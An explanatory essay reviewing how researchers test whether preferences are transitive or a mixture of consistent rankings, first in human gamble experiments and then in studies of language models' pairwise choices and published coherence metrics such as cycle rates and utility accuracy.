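In Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, a person has one set of preferences during a short session but sometimes mistakenly gives an answer that doesn't match them. The preferences may or may not be transitive, and they can change between sessions. The researcher asks every question twice in each session, with other questions in between, and uses disagreements between the two answers to estimate how often the person makes mistakes.

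If someone is asked the same question twice and has probability e of making a mistake each time, the probability that exactly one answer is a mistake, and so that the two answers differ, is 2e(1 − e). Someone who changes their answer 18 per cent of the time therefore has an error rate of 10 per cent. The calculation doesn't assume that the person's preferences are transitive, and each question can have its own error rate.

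Repeated cycles are strong evidence that a person's preferences are cyclic. Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent on each of three questions. A person with the ranking ABC needs only one mistake to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so this cycle appears about 8 per cent of the time. It appears twice in less than 1 per cent of sessions, compared with 53 per cent for a person who really has these cyclic preferences.

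Three questions have eight possible patterns of answers, six transitive and two cyclic. Asking each question twice gives 64 combinations. The researcher finds the error rates and the shares of the eight patterns that best fit the frequencies of these combinations, then repeats the fit with both cyclic shares set to zero. If the second fit is significantly worse, the researcher rejects transitivity.

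The method depends on preferences staying the same within a session. A person who changes their mind between the two presentations appears to have made a mistake. Birnbaum reports simulations in which the test of transitivity still gave the right answer when preferences changed within sessions, but it remains hard to tell a real change of mind from a mistake.

On gambles like Tversky's, the method mostly supported Regenwetter and colleagues' conclusion. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 1 per cent of their participants had cyclic preferences over the three gambles they analysed this way. Among the 183 people who changed at most one of their ten answers, 141 shared one ranking and 17 had the reverse ranking.

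### Transitive in different ways

Some people may keep one ranking and make mistakes, while others move between several rankings. *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways* (Cavagnaro and Davis‐Stober, 2014) argues that earlier studies disagreed because they modelled the variability of choices differently. Cavagnaro and Davis‐Stober ask both whether and how transitivity holds for each person. They too used gambles like Tversky's, and according to Birnbaum's later account, they found that almost everyone satisfied transitivity in some form.

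This distinction can change how researchers classify people. Kalenscher and colleagues looked for brain activity that accompanies intransitive preferences, and they identified intransitive people with a numerical index. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected in a commentary that the index was not based on a model of choice, and they reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model.

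*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the mixture model to people with damage to a brain area involved in valuing options. Earlier work had suggested that such people choose inconsistently. Their choices fitted a mixture of transitive rankings, but they moved between rankings more than other people did. If the mixture model describes them correctly, the damage made their preferences less stable but not cyclic.

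### People who do choose in cycles

Better evidence for intransitive people came from gambles that Butler and Pogrebna designed for the purpose in 2018. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes. In a later version of the experiment, the colour of a marble drawn from an urn determined the prize:

| Marble | Gamble X | Gamble Y | Gamble Z | Ranking by prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $15 | $10 | $27 | ZXY |
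| White | $15 | $10 | $5 | XYZ |
| Blue | $3 | $10 | $5 | YZX |

These are Condorcet's three rankings, with colours in place of voters. A person who takes whichever gamble pays more on two of the three colours will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, like May's flat-hunter.

Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people eleven sets of three such gambles, asking each question twice. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the sets, held by an estimated 51, 34 and 38 per cent of people. The 51 per cent is uncertain because the model fitted that set badly, but 26 of the 100 people gave the same three cyclic answers to that set both times. If everyone had answered at random, only one or two would have done so.

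Most of these cycles ran opposite to the direction that the majority of prizes predicts. In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, Butler (2020) replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had deliberately left open the direction of any cycles.

A group experiment can't show whether a few people choose in cycles all the time or many people do so occasionally. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) took the four sets with the most cycles and asked 24 students every question twice in each of 30 sessions. After Birnbaum excluded two students who answered almost at random, seven of the remaining 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time.

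One student nearly always chose according to the majority of colours, and the predicted cycle made up an estimated 95 per cent of that student's true preferences. Another almost perfectly followed the same cycle on two of the four sets and a consistent ranking on the other two.

A third student, S20, was a real example of Birnbaum's original objection. For 21 sessions, this student mostly followed a consistent ranking on two of the sets. The student then switched to the colour-majority cycle on all four sets and gave only cyclic answers in the last eight sessions. Pooled over the whole experiment, the choices on one set had a cycle sum of 1.78 and a transitive majority relation, so they passed both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity despite the cyclic answers at the end. Three of the seven cyclic students satisfied the triangle inequality perfectly.

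These figures are not an estimate of how common intransitive people are, because the gambles were designed to produce cycles and Birnbaum picked the four sets that had produced the most. Even so, the most common pattern was transitive for 20 of the 22 students, and cycles made up only about 14 per cent of the estimated preferences. The answers of three students, including S20, departed significantly from the true-and-error model. This hardly matters for S20, whose eight sessions of unbroken cycles are clear without any model.

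The two methods sometimes agree. Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2015) tried to induce cycles by describing options with unfamiliar attributes or leaving some information out. In one experiment, the triangle inequality identified five of 22 people as intransitive. Müller-Trede later applied the true-and-error model and found the same five.

Ranyard and colleagues made a weaker case in 2020. Birnbaum reports that they collected data on 129 people from seven studies of Tversky's kind of gamble, and fitted a model in which people compare prizes with prizes and chances with chances. The model was acceptable for about 85 per cent of the people, and about 30 per cent had majority cycles of the kind it predicts. But their analysis used choice proportions, so at least some of these cycles could have come from people changing between consistent rankings.

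Their model also has trouble with other experiments. If people compare gambles one attribute at a time, an attribute that is the same in both gambles shouldn't affect the choice. Birnbaum and Gutierrez offered people a choice between two gambles:

- $4.25 if they won and $3.25 if they lost
- $7.25 if they won and $1.25 if they lost

Both gambles had the same chance of winning. An estimated 95 per cent of people preferred the first gamble when that chance was 5 per cent, but only 7 per cent did when it was 95 per cent. Birnbaum reports that even the few people with systematic cycles failed tests of this kind. So some people may well choose in cycles, but probably not for the reason Tversky gave. Birnbaum suspects that two wheels with slightly different chances look identical to them.

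### Where the two sides agree

Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture containing intransitive preferences might explain their data as well as their own model, a mixture of rankings. They prefer their model because it is simpler and fits the data even though it rules out most possible results. Birnbaum's estimates for Tversky's gambles give them little reason to change their minds. But for Butler and Pogrebna's gambles, a simpler model that fits the pooled choices would have missed S20.

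Neither side thinks a majority cycle alone shows that a chooser is intransitive, though Birnbaum considers one a useful hint about where to look. He followed up Participant 4's cycle by checking how often all four choices in it occurred in the same round, and found that they did in 12 of 20 rounds.

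## Do language models' choices fit a mixture of consistent rankings?

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles to ten models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. As in the earlier reanalysis of Tversky's data, which Davis-Stober had worked on, they tested whether the choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and whether a mixture of rankings could have produced them.

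Five of the models were base models, and the other five were "chat" or "instruct" versions that Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. Song and colleagues used three of Tversky's sets of gambles and two from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's later experiment, with five gambles in each set. They presented every question in six formats, giving the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars", or with a dollar sign. Each model answered each question ten times with the two gambles in each order, with no memory of its earlier answers. That made 60,000 choices, or 20 for each combination of model, pair of gambles and format.

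Some base models didn't give a usable answer. Llama 3 8B wrote that it chose Gamble 1, then that it chose Gamble 2, then that it chose neither. So the researchers ended each prompt with "I choose Gamble" and let the model add one token.

For each model, set of gambles and format, they calculated one Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity and one for the mixture. They counted a value below 0.316 as a failure and a value above 3.16 as substantial support.

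Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were failures, ten for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question used both percentages and dollar signs. The mixture generally had a higher Bayes factor than weak stochastic transitivity for every model except Llama 3 70B Instruct.

This was an early result on models that are now very old, and it covers only simple gambles and answers without any reasoning.

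### Why the mixture usually won

The Llama models' good fit to a mixture doesn't show that they had several characters. A model that ignores the gambles and always picks the first one would fit well too. When its answers are pooled over both orders, it chooses each gamble in 10 out of 20 trials. About 95 per cent of the choice probabilities that are plausible given these answers fit a mixture, compared with 5 per cent of all possible ones. The Bayes factor is therefore about 19 in favour of the mixture, close to the maximum for five options.

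The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is exactly 1 in this case. Each pair is equally likely to lean either way, so the data provide no evidence about whether the majority relation has a cycle. A model with no preferences would thus look like a strong case for a mixture of rankings.

A language model that followed one ranking in every trial would get the opposite result. Nearly all the plausible choice probabilities would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, giving a Bayes factor of about 8.5. The mixture would have a lower Bayes factor, because a perfect ranking is a corner of the polytope and many of the plausible points around it fall just outside the polytope.

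Which condition is better supported therefore depends heavily on how firm the answers are. The base models' choices consistently supported the mixture, as we would expect if they often answered by position or at random. Llama 3 70B Instruct may simply have had firmer preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before their analysis, so their results can't settle this.

The same problem affects the finding that only chat and instruct models failed the mixture test. Song and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made the answers more variable. But a model whose pooled answers are all near 50–50 can hardly fail the test, so the base models may have passed because they had few preferences that could be inconsistent.

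The answers were also less independent than the Bayes factors assume, because the researchers reused the same ten random seeds for every question, and their published list contains one seed twice.

### Looking for more than one noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues took a different approach. They first tried to rule out a single noisy ranking, and then fitted several rankings to the same data. They used seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and four lists of 50 items:

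- jokes, where the model chose the funnier one
- American cities, where it chose the one with more people
- radioactive isotopes, where it chose the one with the longer half-life
- people in the path of a runaway car, where it chose the one to sacrifice

The last list came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected people's judgements about what a self-driving car should do. Each list gives 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

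Their test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. It orders the items by their average share of wins. For each triple in that order, it calculates how far P(AC) falls below the larger of P(AB) and P(BC), then averages these shortfalls over all triples.

Some shortfall would occur by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between the two items' average shares of wins. The curve could take any shape that never fell as the gap grew. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve. In nearly all cases, the model's actual shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

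In one triple, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. This is a majority cycle, but choices can fail to fit a mixture of consistent rankings without one. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a model that compares texts in replications of political science studies. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in about 20 per cent of the triples checked, and weak stochastic transitivity in fewer than 2 per cent. JEV usually ranked the texts in a consistent order, but the margins between them were less consistent.

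### Was it the wording or the order?

Chawla and colleagues asked every question in four wordings and both orders, so the wording or the order could have caused the violations. They repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations and found excess shortfalls in all of them. The median excess ranged from 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine to 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The second figure is statistically significant but too small to matter.

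Fixing the order doesn't remove a pull towards one position, however. It can even turn such a pull into a cycle. Suppose a model scores X at 0, Y at 1 and Z at 2, measured in log-odds, and has a pull of 1.5 towards the first option. If the researcher always lists X before Y, Y before Z, and X before Z, the log-odds are:

- X over Y: 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 0.5
- Y over Z: 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5
- Z over X: 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5

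The model makes each of these choices 62 per cent of the time, so the majority relation has a cycle even though the model has a single ranking, Z over Y over X. This could happen in the control because each of its conditions either always lists the lower-numbered item first or always lists it second.

Averaging over both orders would remove the violation in this example. A bigger difference between two scores always gives a higher average probability, so a constant pull can't cause violations of strong stochastic transitivity in the averaged data. The main test pooled both orders, but it also pooled the four wordings, so neither test rules out both explanations at once. The appendix describes a version that averages over the orders, but the table of results covers only the fixed orders.

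### What the test rules out

Chawla and colleagues' test rules out a single utility with noise that has the same distribution for every option. But the amount of noise may differ between options, so their conclusion that no single utility, however noisy, can explain the choices is too strong.

In a Thurstonian model whose utilities have averages μ and variances σ²,

P(AB) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

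where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The classical Thurstone model, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes, gives every option the same variance. If the variances differ, an option with a large variance has choice probabilities closer to one half in all its comparisons. The earlier Thurstonian example had a shortfall of 0.29, with only one average utility per option and no majority cycle.

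Chawla and colleagues present Mazeika and colleagues' work as the main example of the single-ranking view. Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance to each outcome, so violations of strong stochastic transitivity don't refute their model. Majority cycles, which violate weak stochastic transitivity, would refute it, but the appendix has no table of results for that condition. Its second measure checks whether the odds multiply as the Bradley–Terry model requires, which is even stricter than strong stochastic transitivity.

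### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, which they call components. They also let each component answer some questions at random. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(AB) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_Ak − θ_Bk)))]

Here π_k is the weight of component k, α_k is the chance that it answers by coin toss, and θ_Ak is its score for A. For example, suppose one component has weight 0.7 and strongly favours A, and the other has weight 0.3 and strongly favours B. If each answers by coin toss 10 per cent of the time, the model chooses A with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

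The fitting method starts with a mild assumption in favour of few components. Chawla and colleagues report the result as an effective number of rankings, which is e raised to the entropy of the weights. One ranking with all the weight counts as 1, two with equal weights count as 2, and two with unequal weights fall in between.

| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
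| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

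People's answers to the Moral Machine split into three components. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26 per cent, is roughly the reverse and favours saving doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The third, with the remaining 15 per cent, is a ranking that the researchers don't try to interpret. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which correlates at 0.68 with the people's largest component.

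The older Gemma 3 12B's choices are harder to describe. Under one of its two main components, the model saves pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers. Its overall ranking is almost uncorrelated (0.06) with that of Gemma 4 31B, although Google made both models.

If the components are real, comparing two models by their average rankings can be misleading. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar average rankings on the Moral Machine, but some of their components differ. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar components despite dissimilar average rankings.

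### Does the mixture explain the violations?

With half-lives, models with larger violations did not tend to need more rankings, as we would expect if the violations came from mixing several rankings. The table shows how far each model's shortfall exceeded the simulated shortfalls, taking the median over the eight combinations of wording and order.

| | Excess shortfall | Effective number of rankings |
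|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.055 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.021 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.019 | 1.99 |

OLMo 3 7B had the largest violations and only one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had much smaller violations and about four rankings. The other tasks have similar exceptions. On jokes, for example, Gemma 4 31B had the smallest violations of the seven models but the second-highest number of rankings.

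A single Bradley–Terry component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, with or without coin tosses, so a fit that finds only one ranking doesn't explain the violations. The method may have missed some structure. The fits used pooled answers, unlike the figures in the table, so the violations might also come from something that pooling largely removes, such as a bias towards one position.

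The stronger evidence for several rankings comes from prediction. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group with the model fitted to the other four. A model with too many rankings would fit noise and should predict badly. In most cases, though, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin tosses.

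The improvement was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say this is because the answers on the last two tasks came almost entirely from one ranking. But their estimates show several rankings for five of the seven models on jokes, and for four on city populations. The extra rankings apparently did little to improve prediction.

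Where prediction did improve, one score per item was probably not enough to describe the choices. A mixture gives each item up to five scores, but other models would also give each item more than one. Chawla and colleagues list two alternatives. The chooser could compare the items on several criteria, like May's flat-hunter, or the noise could be correlated between items. They didn't compare the mixture with either of these, or with a Thurstonian model that has a separate variance for each item, so its better predictions than the simplest model's don't rule out any of the three.

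### Rankings without characters

DeepSeek-R1 14B had about three effective rankings of American cities by population, even though populations have a right answer and we wouldn't expect several systems of values to be behind the choices. Denver was the 19th largest city, but the component with the most weight placed it 41st, and two others, with weights of 29 and 12 per cent, placed it third.

Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. Perhaps DeepSeek sometimes used the population of Denver's whole metropolitan area, which is several times larger than the city's. The mixture could then describe the answers accurately, since a model that uses a different number does rank the cities differently in that run, but the difference would come from a mistaken fact about Denver rather than from a character with its own values.

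A Thurstonian model would explain Denver's results more simply, by giving Denver a large variance and most other cities a small one. Denver would then rank near the top in some draws and near the bottom in others. A mixture with few components has to represent this with separate rankings of all 50 cities.

Characters make items move together in the ranking, and independent noise doesn't. When a character that protects the vulnerable answers, children and pregnant women should both be more likely to be spared, whereas an independent draw that favours children has no bearing on pregnant women. People's two main components on the Moral Machine look like groups of items moving together, but Denver looks like one item moving alone.

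Correlated noise can also make items move together, even within one character. If the weight a model gives to youth varied smoothly from answer to answer, children of every kind would move up and down the ranking together, but the answers wouldn't fall into distinct rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish this from a real mixture.

Some of the mixing may also come from the prompts. Two of the four wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian in the joke task. One version of the test for violations treated the wordings separately, but the mixture fits pooled them. A component could therefore reflect a role the researchers assigned, or just a change in wording. Fitting each wording separately would show whether the same components appear every time.

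### How well can the method recover the rankings?

Chawla and colleagues checked their method on artificial data with known components. With one component, the recovered scores were almost perfect. With five, the recovered scores correlated with the true ones at 0.95 in the example shown. However, the scores of the rarer components were less accurate, and the method underestimated the number of coin tosses. Recovery failed when most answers were random or when many components had similar scores. They report good recovery for up to four components, although the full list of simulations in the appendix covers only one, two, three and five.

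This casts doubt on the highest estimates. DeepSeek-R1 14B's estimate on the Moral Machine is 4.89, close to the maximum of five, so the method gave nearly equal weight to all five components. Fitting the choices might take more than five rankings, or the five components might only approximate choices that don't come from a mixture of a few rankings at all.

The artificial data came from the mixture model itself, so the simulations show only that the method works when the model is true. A more useful check would generate answers from one ranking with unequal variances, or from a chooser that uses several criteria, and see how many rankings the method finds.

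The fit uses only the number of wins for each pair. Pairwise data usually can't determine the characters' shares, so the estimated weights depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, the limit of five components, and the starting assumptions about the scores. If these are wrong, the fit could still predict well with incorrect components.

We still lack evidence beyond the choices themselves. Chawla and colleagues suggest analysing the models' written reasoning or internal activity. The case for a status-based component would be much stronger if the reasoning appealed to social status in about the share of runs that the fit assigns to that component, and if those runs gave the answers the component predicts. The human data lack this kind of check too. The researchers pooled everyone's votes, so we don't know whether any individual follows one of the three rankings.

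Some researchers assume that a language model has only one set of preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) considers a choice model whose parameters vary between individuals, but rejects it because the study isn't describing a population of decision-makers. If the role-play account is right, that decision excludes the main possibility worth testing. Fitting both kinds of choice model and comparing their predictions, as Chawla and colleagues did, is better than choosing one in advance.

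### Testing the mixture directly

Like every fixed mixture of rankings, the mixture Bradley–Terry model must satisfy the triangle inequality, but Chawla and colleagues didn't check whether the language models' choices satisfy it. Fifty items give 39,200 inequalities, two for each triple, which a computer could check almost instantly. A proper test would also have to allow for sampling error.

Wasson and colleagues tested the full mixture condition on newer models. They showed each model two short descriptions of wrongdoing at a time and asked which was morally worse. One description had a boy throwing rocks at cows, and another had a former general saying publicly that he would never buy American products. Each description represented one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They used six blocks with one description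 per principle and tested each block in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

| | Weak stochastic transitivity | One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | Fits a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
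| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues see little evidence here that the models sample from several consistent rankings. The result is the most direct evidence against the mixture explanation for pairwise choices, and it has no sampling error. The models answered without reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that reason first.

The test is also very strict, because even a small departure from a mixture counts as a failure. Suppose a model chooses A over B and B over C 99 per cent of the time, and A over C 95 per cent of the time. It almost always follows one ranking, but it fails because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. At least three of the eight sets in the table's 90 per cent column failed the test. The paper doesn't report how far the failing sets were from the nearest mixture, which would be more informative than the number of failures.

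Thirteen successes in 60 is also far more than arbitrary choice probabilities would produce. With five options, only 5 per cent of all possible choice probabilities fit a mixture. The share must be lower with seven, because every group of five among them has to fit as well, so we would expect fewer than three successes. The result doesn't show that the models have several characters, since a single ranking with the same chance of a slip on every pair would also pass.

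### The effect of order on the direct test

The order of the descriptions made a large difference. Reversing it changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In Grok's fourth block, the violation of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second least bad. If each answer came from a fixed mixture of characters that ignored the order, reversing it should have had no effect.

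Some failures could still come from consistent rankings combined with a pull towards one position. Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, and the example of X, Y and Z shows how a pull can create a cycle when the order is fixed. The pull could vary between pairs, so it might also account for some of the larger reversals.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition. Gemini was one of the four, even though none of its individual sets fitted a mixture. Averaging can produce a fit where the individual sets had none, but it cannot remove a fit that all the sets share, because an average of mixtures is always a mixture. They call the result an aggregation artifact.

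The researchers slightly overstate their finding when they claim that the average rankings match none of the individual ones. GPT-5.2's average ranking is exactly the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block. Averaging over the two orders can remove a pull towards one position, while averaging over the six blocks combines answers about different descriptions. The paper reports only the combined effect, so we can't tell how many sets would have passed if the researchers had corrected for order alone.

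This may partly explain why the Llama models did so much better in the earlier study, where the mixture failed only ten of 300 tests. Song and colleagues pooled both orders, used five options instead of seven, and allowed for sampling error, each of which makes a failure less likely. Differences between the models, and between gambles and moral questions, could also have contributed.

### Choices from larger menus

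*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) reports the newest test, which rejected a mixture of strict rankings for both GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The test measured the distance between each model's choice probabilities and the nearest such mixture, and DeepSeek was significantly closer than GPT-6 Luna. The method took about two minutes, while existing methods had not finished after 24 hours.

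This rejection doesn't necessarily involve cycles, because the method can test choices from menus of more than two options, which add conditions that pairs alone can't test. In a mixture of rankings, for example, adding C to a menu of A and B can never increase how often A is chosen, because any ranking that puts A first among all three also puts A above B. A model could break this rule whenever C was added and still make pairwise choices that fit a mixture.

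## What do published coherence metrics report for a population of coherent characters?

Most published claims that language models have coherent preferences use simpler measures than a test of the mixture model. The best-known come from *Utility Engineering*, which counts preference cycles and checks how well a single utility function predicts a model's choices.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on a list of 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates Earth. They asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They started with a random selection, fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers, and then kept adding pairs of outcomes that had close fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They sampled ten answers for each pair in each order at temperature 1.

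They report three measures for each model:

- Average confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular option in a pair, averaged over the pairs. Mazeika and colleagues use it as a stand-in for completeness, because a model with high confidence is seldom indifferent.
- The cycle rate comes from randomly chosen triples.
- Utility accuracy is the share of held-back pairs for which the fitted utilities correctly predict which option the model chose more often.

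All three metrics improved with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.87 for confidence, 0.76 for utility accuracy, and −0.79 for the logarithm of the cycle rate. The cycle rate itself fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues ran the analysis on coin flips.

| | Average confidence | Utility accuracy | Cycle rate |
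|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 92.0% | 2.5% |
| Coin flips | 58.7% | 50.3% | 33% |

### One draw or a majority?

A cycle rate can mean two very different things. If a researcher takes one answer for each pair, the chance that the three answers form a cycle is

P(AB) P(BC) P(CA) + P(BA) P(CB) P(AC)

The first product is the probability of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the second is the probability of the reverse cycle. Their sum is one third for Condorcet's three characters, if they are equally likely, and one quarter for choices made by coin flip. If the majority choice is used for each pair, the three characters always produce a cycle.

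The paper doesn't make clear which method it used. A caption mentions "cycles in sampled preferences", which could mean sampled answers or sampled triples. The text cites an appendix for the method, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the February 2025 version and the study's limitations in the later conference version.

Mazeika and colleagues probably used majority choices and counted some ties as violations, though this is only a reconstruction from their coin-flip results. They reported a cycle rate of 33 per cent for coin flips. Single answers should give 25 per cent. Majorities of twenty answers should give only 14 per cent, because many pairs tie. But if a violation also includes cases where A beat B, B beat C, and A only tied with C, the expected rate for majorities rises to 32 per cent. The reported confidence also fits, since twenty coin flips per pair should give 58.8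 per cent.

### Scores for known populations

The table shows the value of each measure for three options when the true choice probabilities are known. Every row except the coin flips describes one or more characters that never contradict themselves.

| Who answers | Average confidence | Cycle rate, one draw per pair | Cycle rate, majority choices | Majority choices that one ranking can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
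| One ranking | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Opposite rankings, 90/10 | 90% | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| Opposite rankings, 60/40 | 60% | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Opposite rankings, 50/50 | 50% | 25% | All ties | – |
| ABC, BCA and CAB, equally often | 67% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% | All ties | – |

With one draw per pair, coherent characters can score worse than coin flips. One third is the worst possible score for a fixed mixture of consistent rankings. To see why, write S for the cycle sum. Expanding the two products shows that the cycle rate equals

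1 − S + P(AB)P(BC) + P(BC)P(CA) + P(CA)P(AB)

For any given cycle sum S, this rate is highest when the three probabilities are equal, and it is then 1 − S + S²/3. A mixture's cycle sum lies between 1 and 2, and over that range the expression is at most one third, which it reaches at both ends. A rate above one third that sampling error couldn't explain would therefore rule out a fixed mixture.

Metrics computed from majority choices can instead hide disagreement between characters. A 60/40 mix of two characters with opposite rankings scores as perfectly coherent, because the more common character's choice wins every pair. The disagreement doesn't affect the cycle rate or utility accuracy, even though two answers to the same question will differ almost half the time.

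Twenty answers per pair are not quite enough to make a 60/40 mix look perfectly coherent. The next table allows for sampling error and assumes that the fitted utilities recover the larger character's ranking.

| Split between opposite rankings | Cycle rate, one draw per pair | Cycle rate, majority of 20 | Pairs where the larger character has a majority of the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 25% | 14% | – |
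| 60/40 | 24% | 8.5% | 76% |
| 70/30 | 21% | 1.6% | 95% |
| 80/20 | 16% | 0.06% | 99.7% |

A model could give one answer in five as a character with exactly the opposite values, and its majority choices would still look almost perfectly coherent. Of the three measures, only average confidence would show a problem, at 80 per cent. For a population of coherent characters, confidence measures how much the characters agree, so a low score might look like indifference even if every character has firm preferences.

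### Characters with unrelated rankings

Exact opposites are an extreme case. Suppose instead that the characters' rankings of a long list are unrelated, as if each were random. With one draw per pair, there are three possibilities for the questions in a triple:

- If the same character answers all three, there is never a cycle.
- If one character answers two and another answers the third, there is a cycle one time in six.
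- If three different characters answer, there is a cycle one time in four.

Averaging over these possibilities gives a simple result. The expected cycle rate is a quarter of the chance that two independent draws bring up different characters:

cycle rate = (1 − Σ w²) / 4

Here the w's are the characters' weights. Two equally likely characters give 12.5 per cent, three give 17 per cent, and a very large number give nearly 25 per cent, which is the rate for coin flips. With majority choices, three equally likely characters give only 5.6 per cent.

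Utility accuracy can also be high for such a population. Three unrelated characters all agree on a quarter of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. Ordering the options by their average rank matches the majority choice on about 79 per cent of the split pairs and about 84 per cent of all pairs. GPT-4o's 92 per cent is about 8 points above this, but 42 points above the coin-flip score of 50. Coin flips are a baseline for having no preferences, and a mixture of unrelated characters would have been a useful second baseline.

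### What a very low cycle rate supports

If the cycles come from single draws, a very low rate is strong evidence of agreement. For two characters with weights w and 1 − w, the cycle rate is w(1 − w) multiplied by the share of triples on which they disagree about at least two of the three pairs. At a cycle rate of 1 per cent, the minority character could therefore give about 1 per cent of the answers if its preferences were exactly opposite to the other's, or about 2 per cent if they were unrelated.

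Characters that differ only in small ways can have larger shares. If one ranks the options ABCD and the other BADC, single draws never form a cycle, whatever share of the answers each character gives. More generally, if the cycle rate is exactly zero, the characters disagree on at most one pair involving each option, so at least two of the three pairs in any triple get the same answer every time.

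The interpretation of GPT-4o's 2.5 per cent cycle rate depends on how it was measured. At GPT-4o's average confidence, a main character mixed with its exact opposite would have a cycle rate of about 9 per cent, and one mixed with an unrelated character would have a rate of about 8 per cent. If the 2.5 per cent comes from single draws, neither mixture explains it well. The model would have to change its answers mostly between options that are close in its ranking, as we would expect from one noisy chooser or from several characters with similar values.

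If the 2.5 per cent comes from majority choices, we can infer much less from it. In the example with an unrelated character, the main character would supply about 81 per cent of the answers and decide every majority. The other 19 per cent could come from a character with any values, or from one with no consistent ranking. A low cycle rate would then show only that the majority relation of the pooled choices is nearly transitive. The coin-flip results suggest that the figure does come from majority choices, so this weaker conclusion is safer.

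### The case for a single value system

Mazeika and colleagues have more evidence than the cycle rate. They fitted the utilities to independent answers on one set of pairs and tested them on others. The utilities predicted 92 per cent of the held-back choices correctly. Noise alone could not produce that accuracy across such a varied list, so the pooled answers must have a real order.

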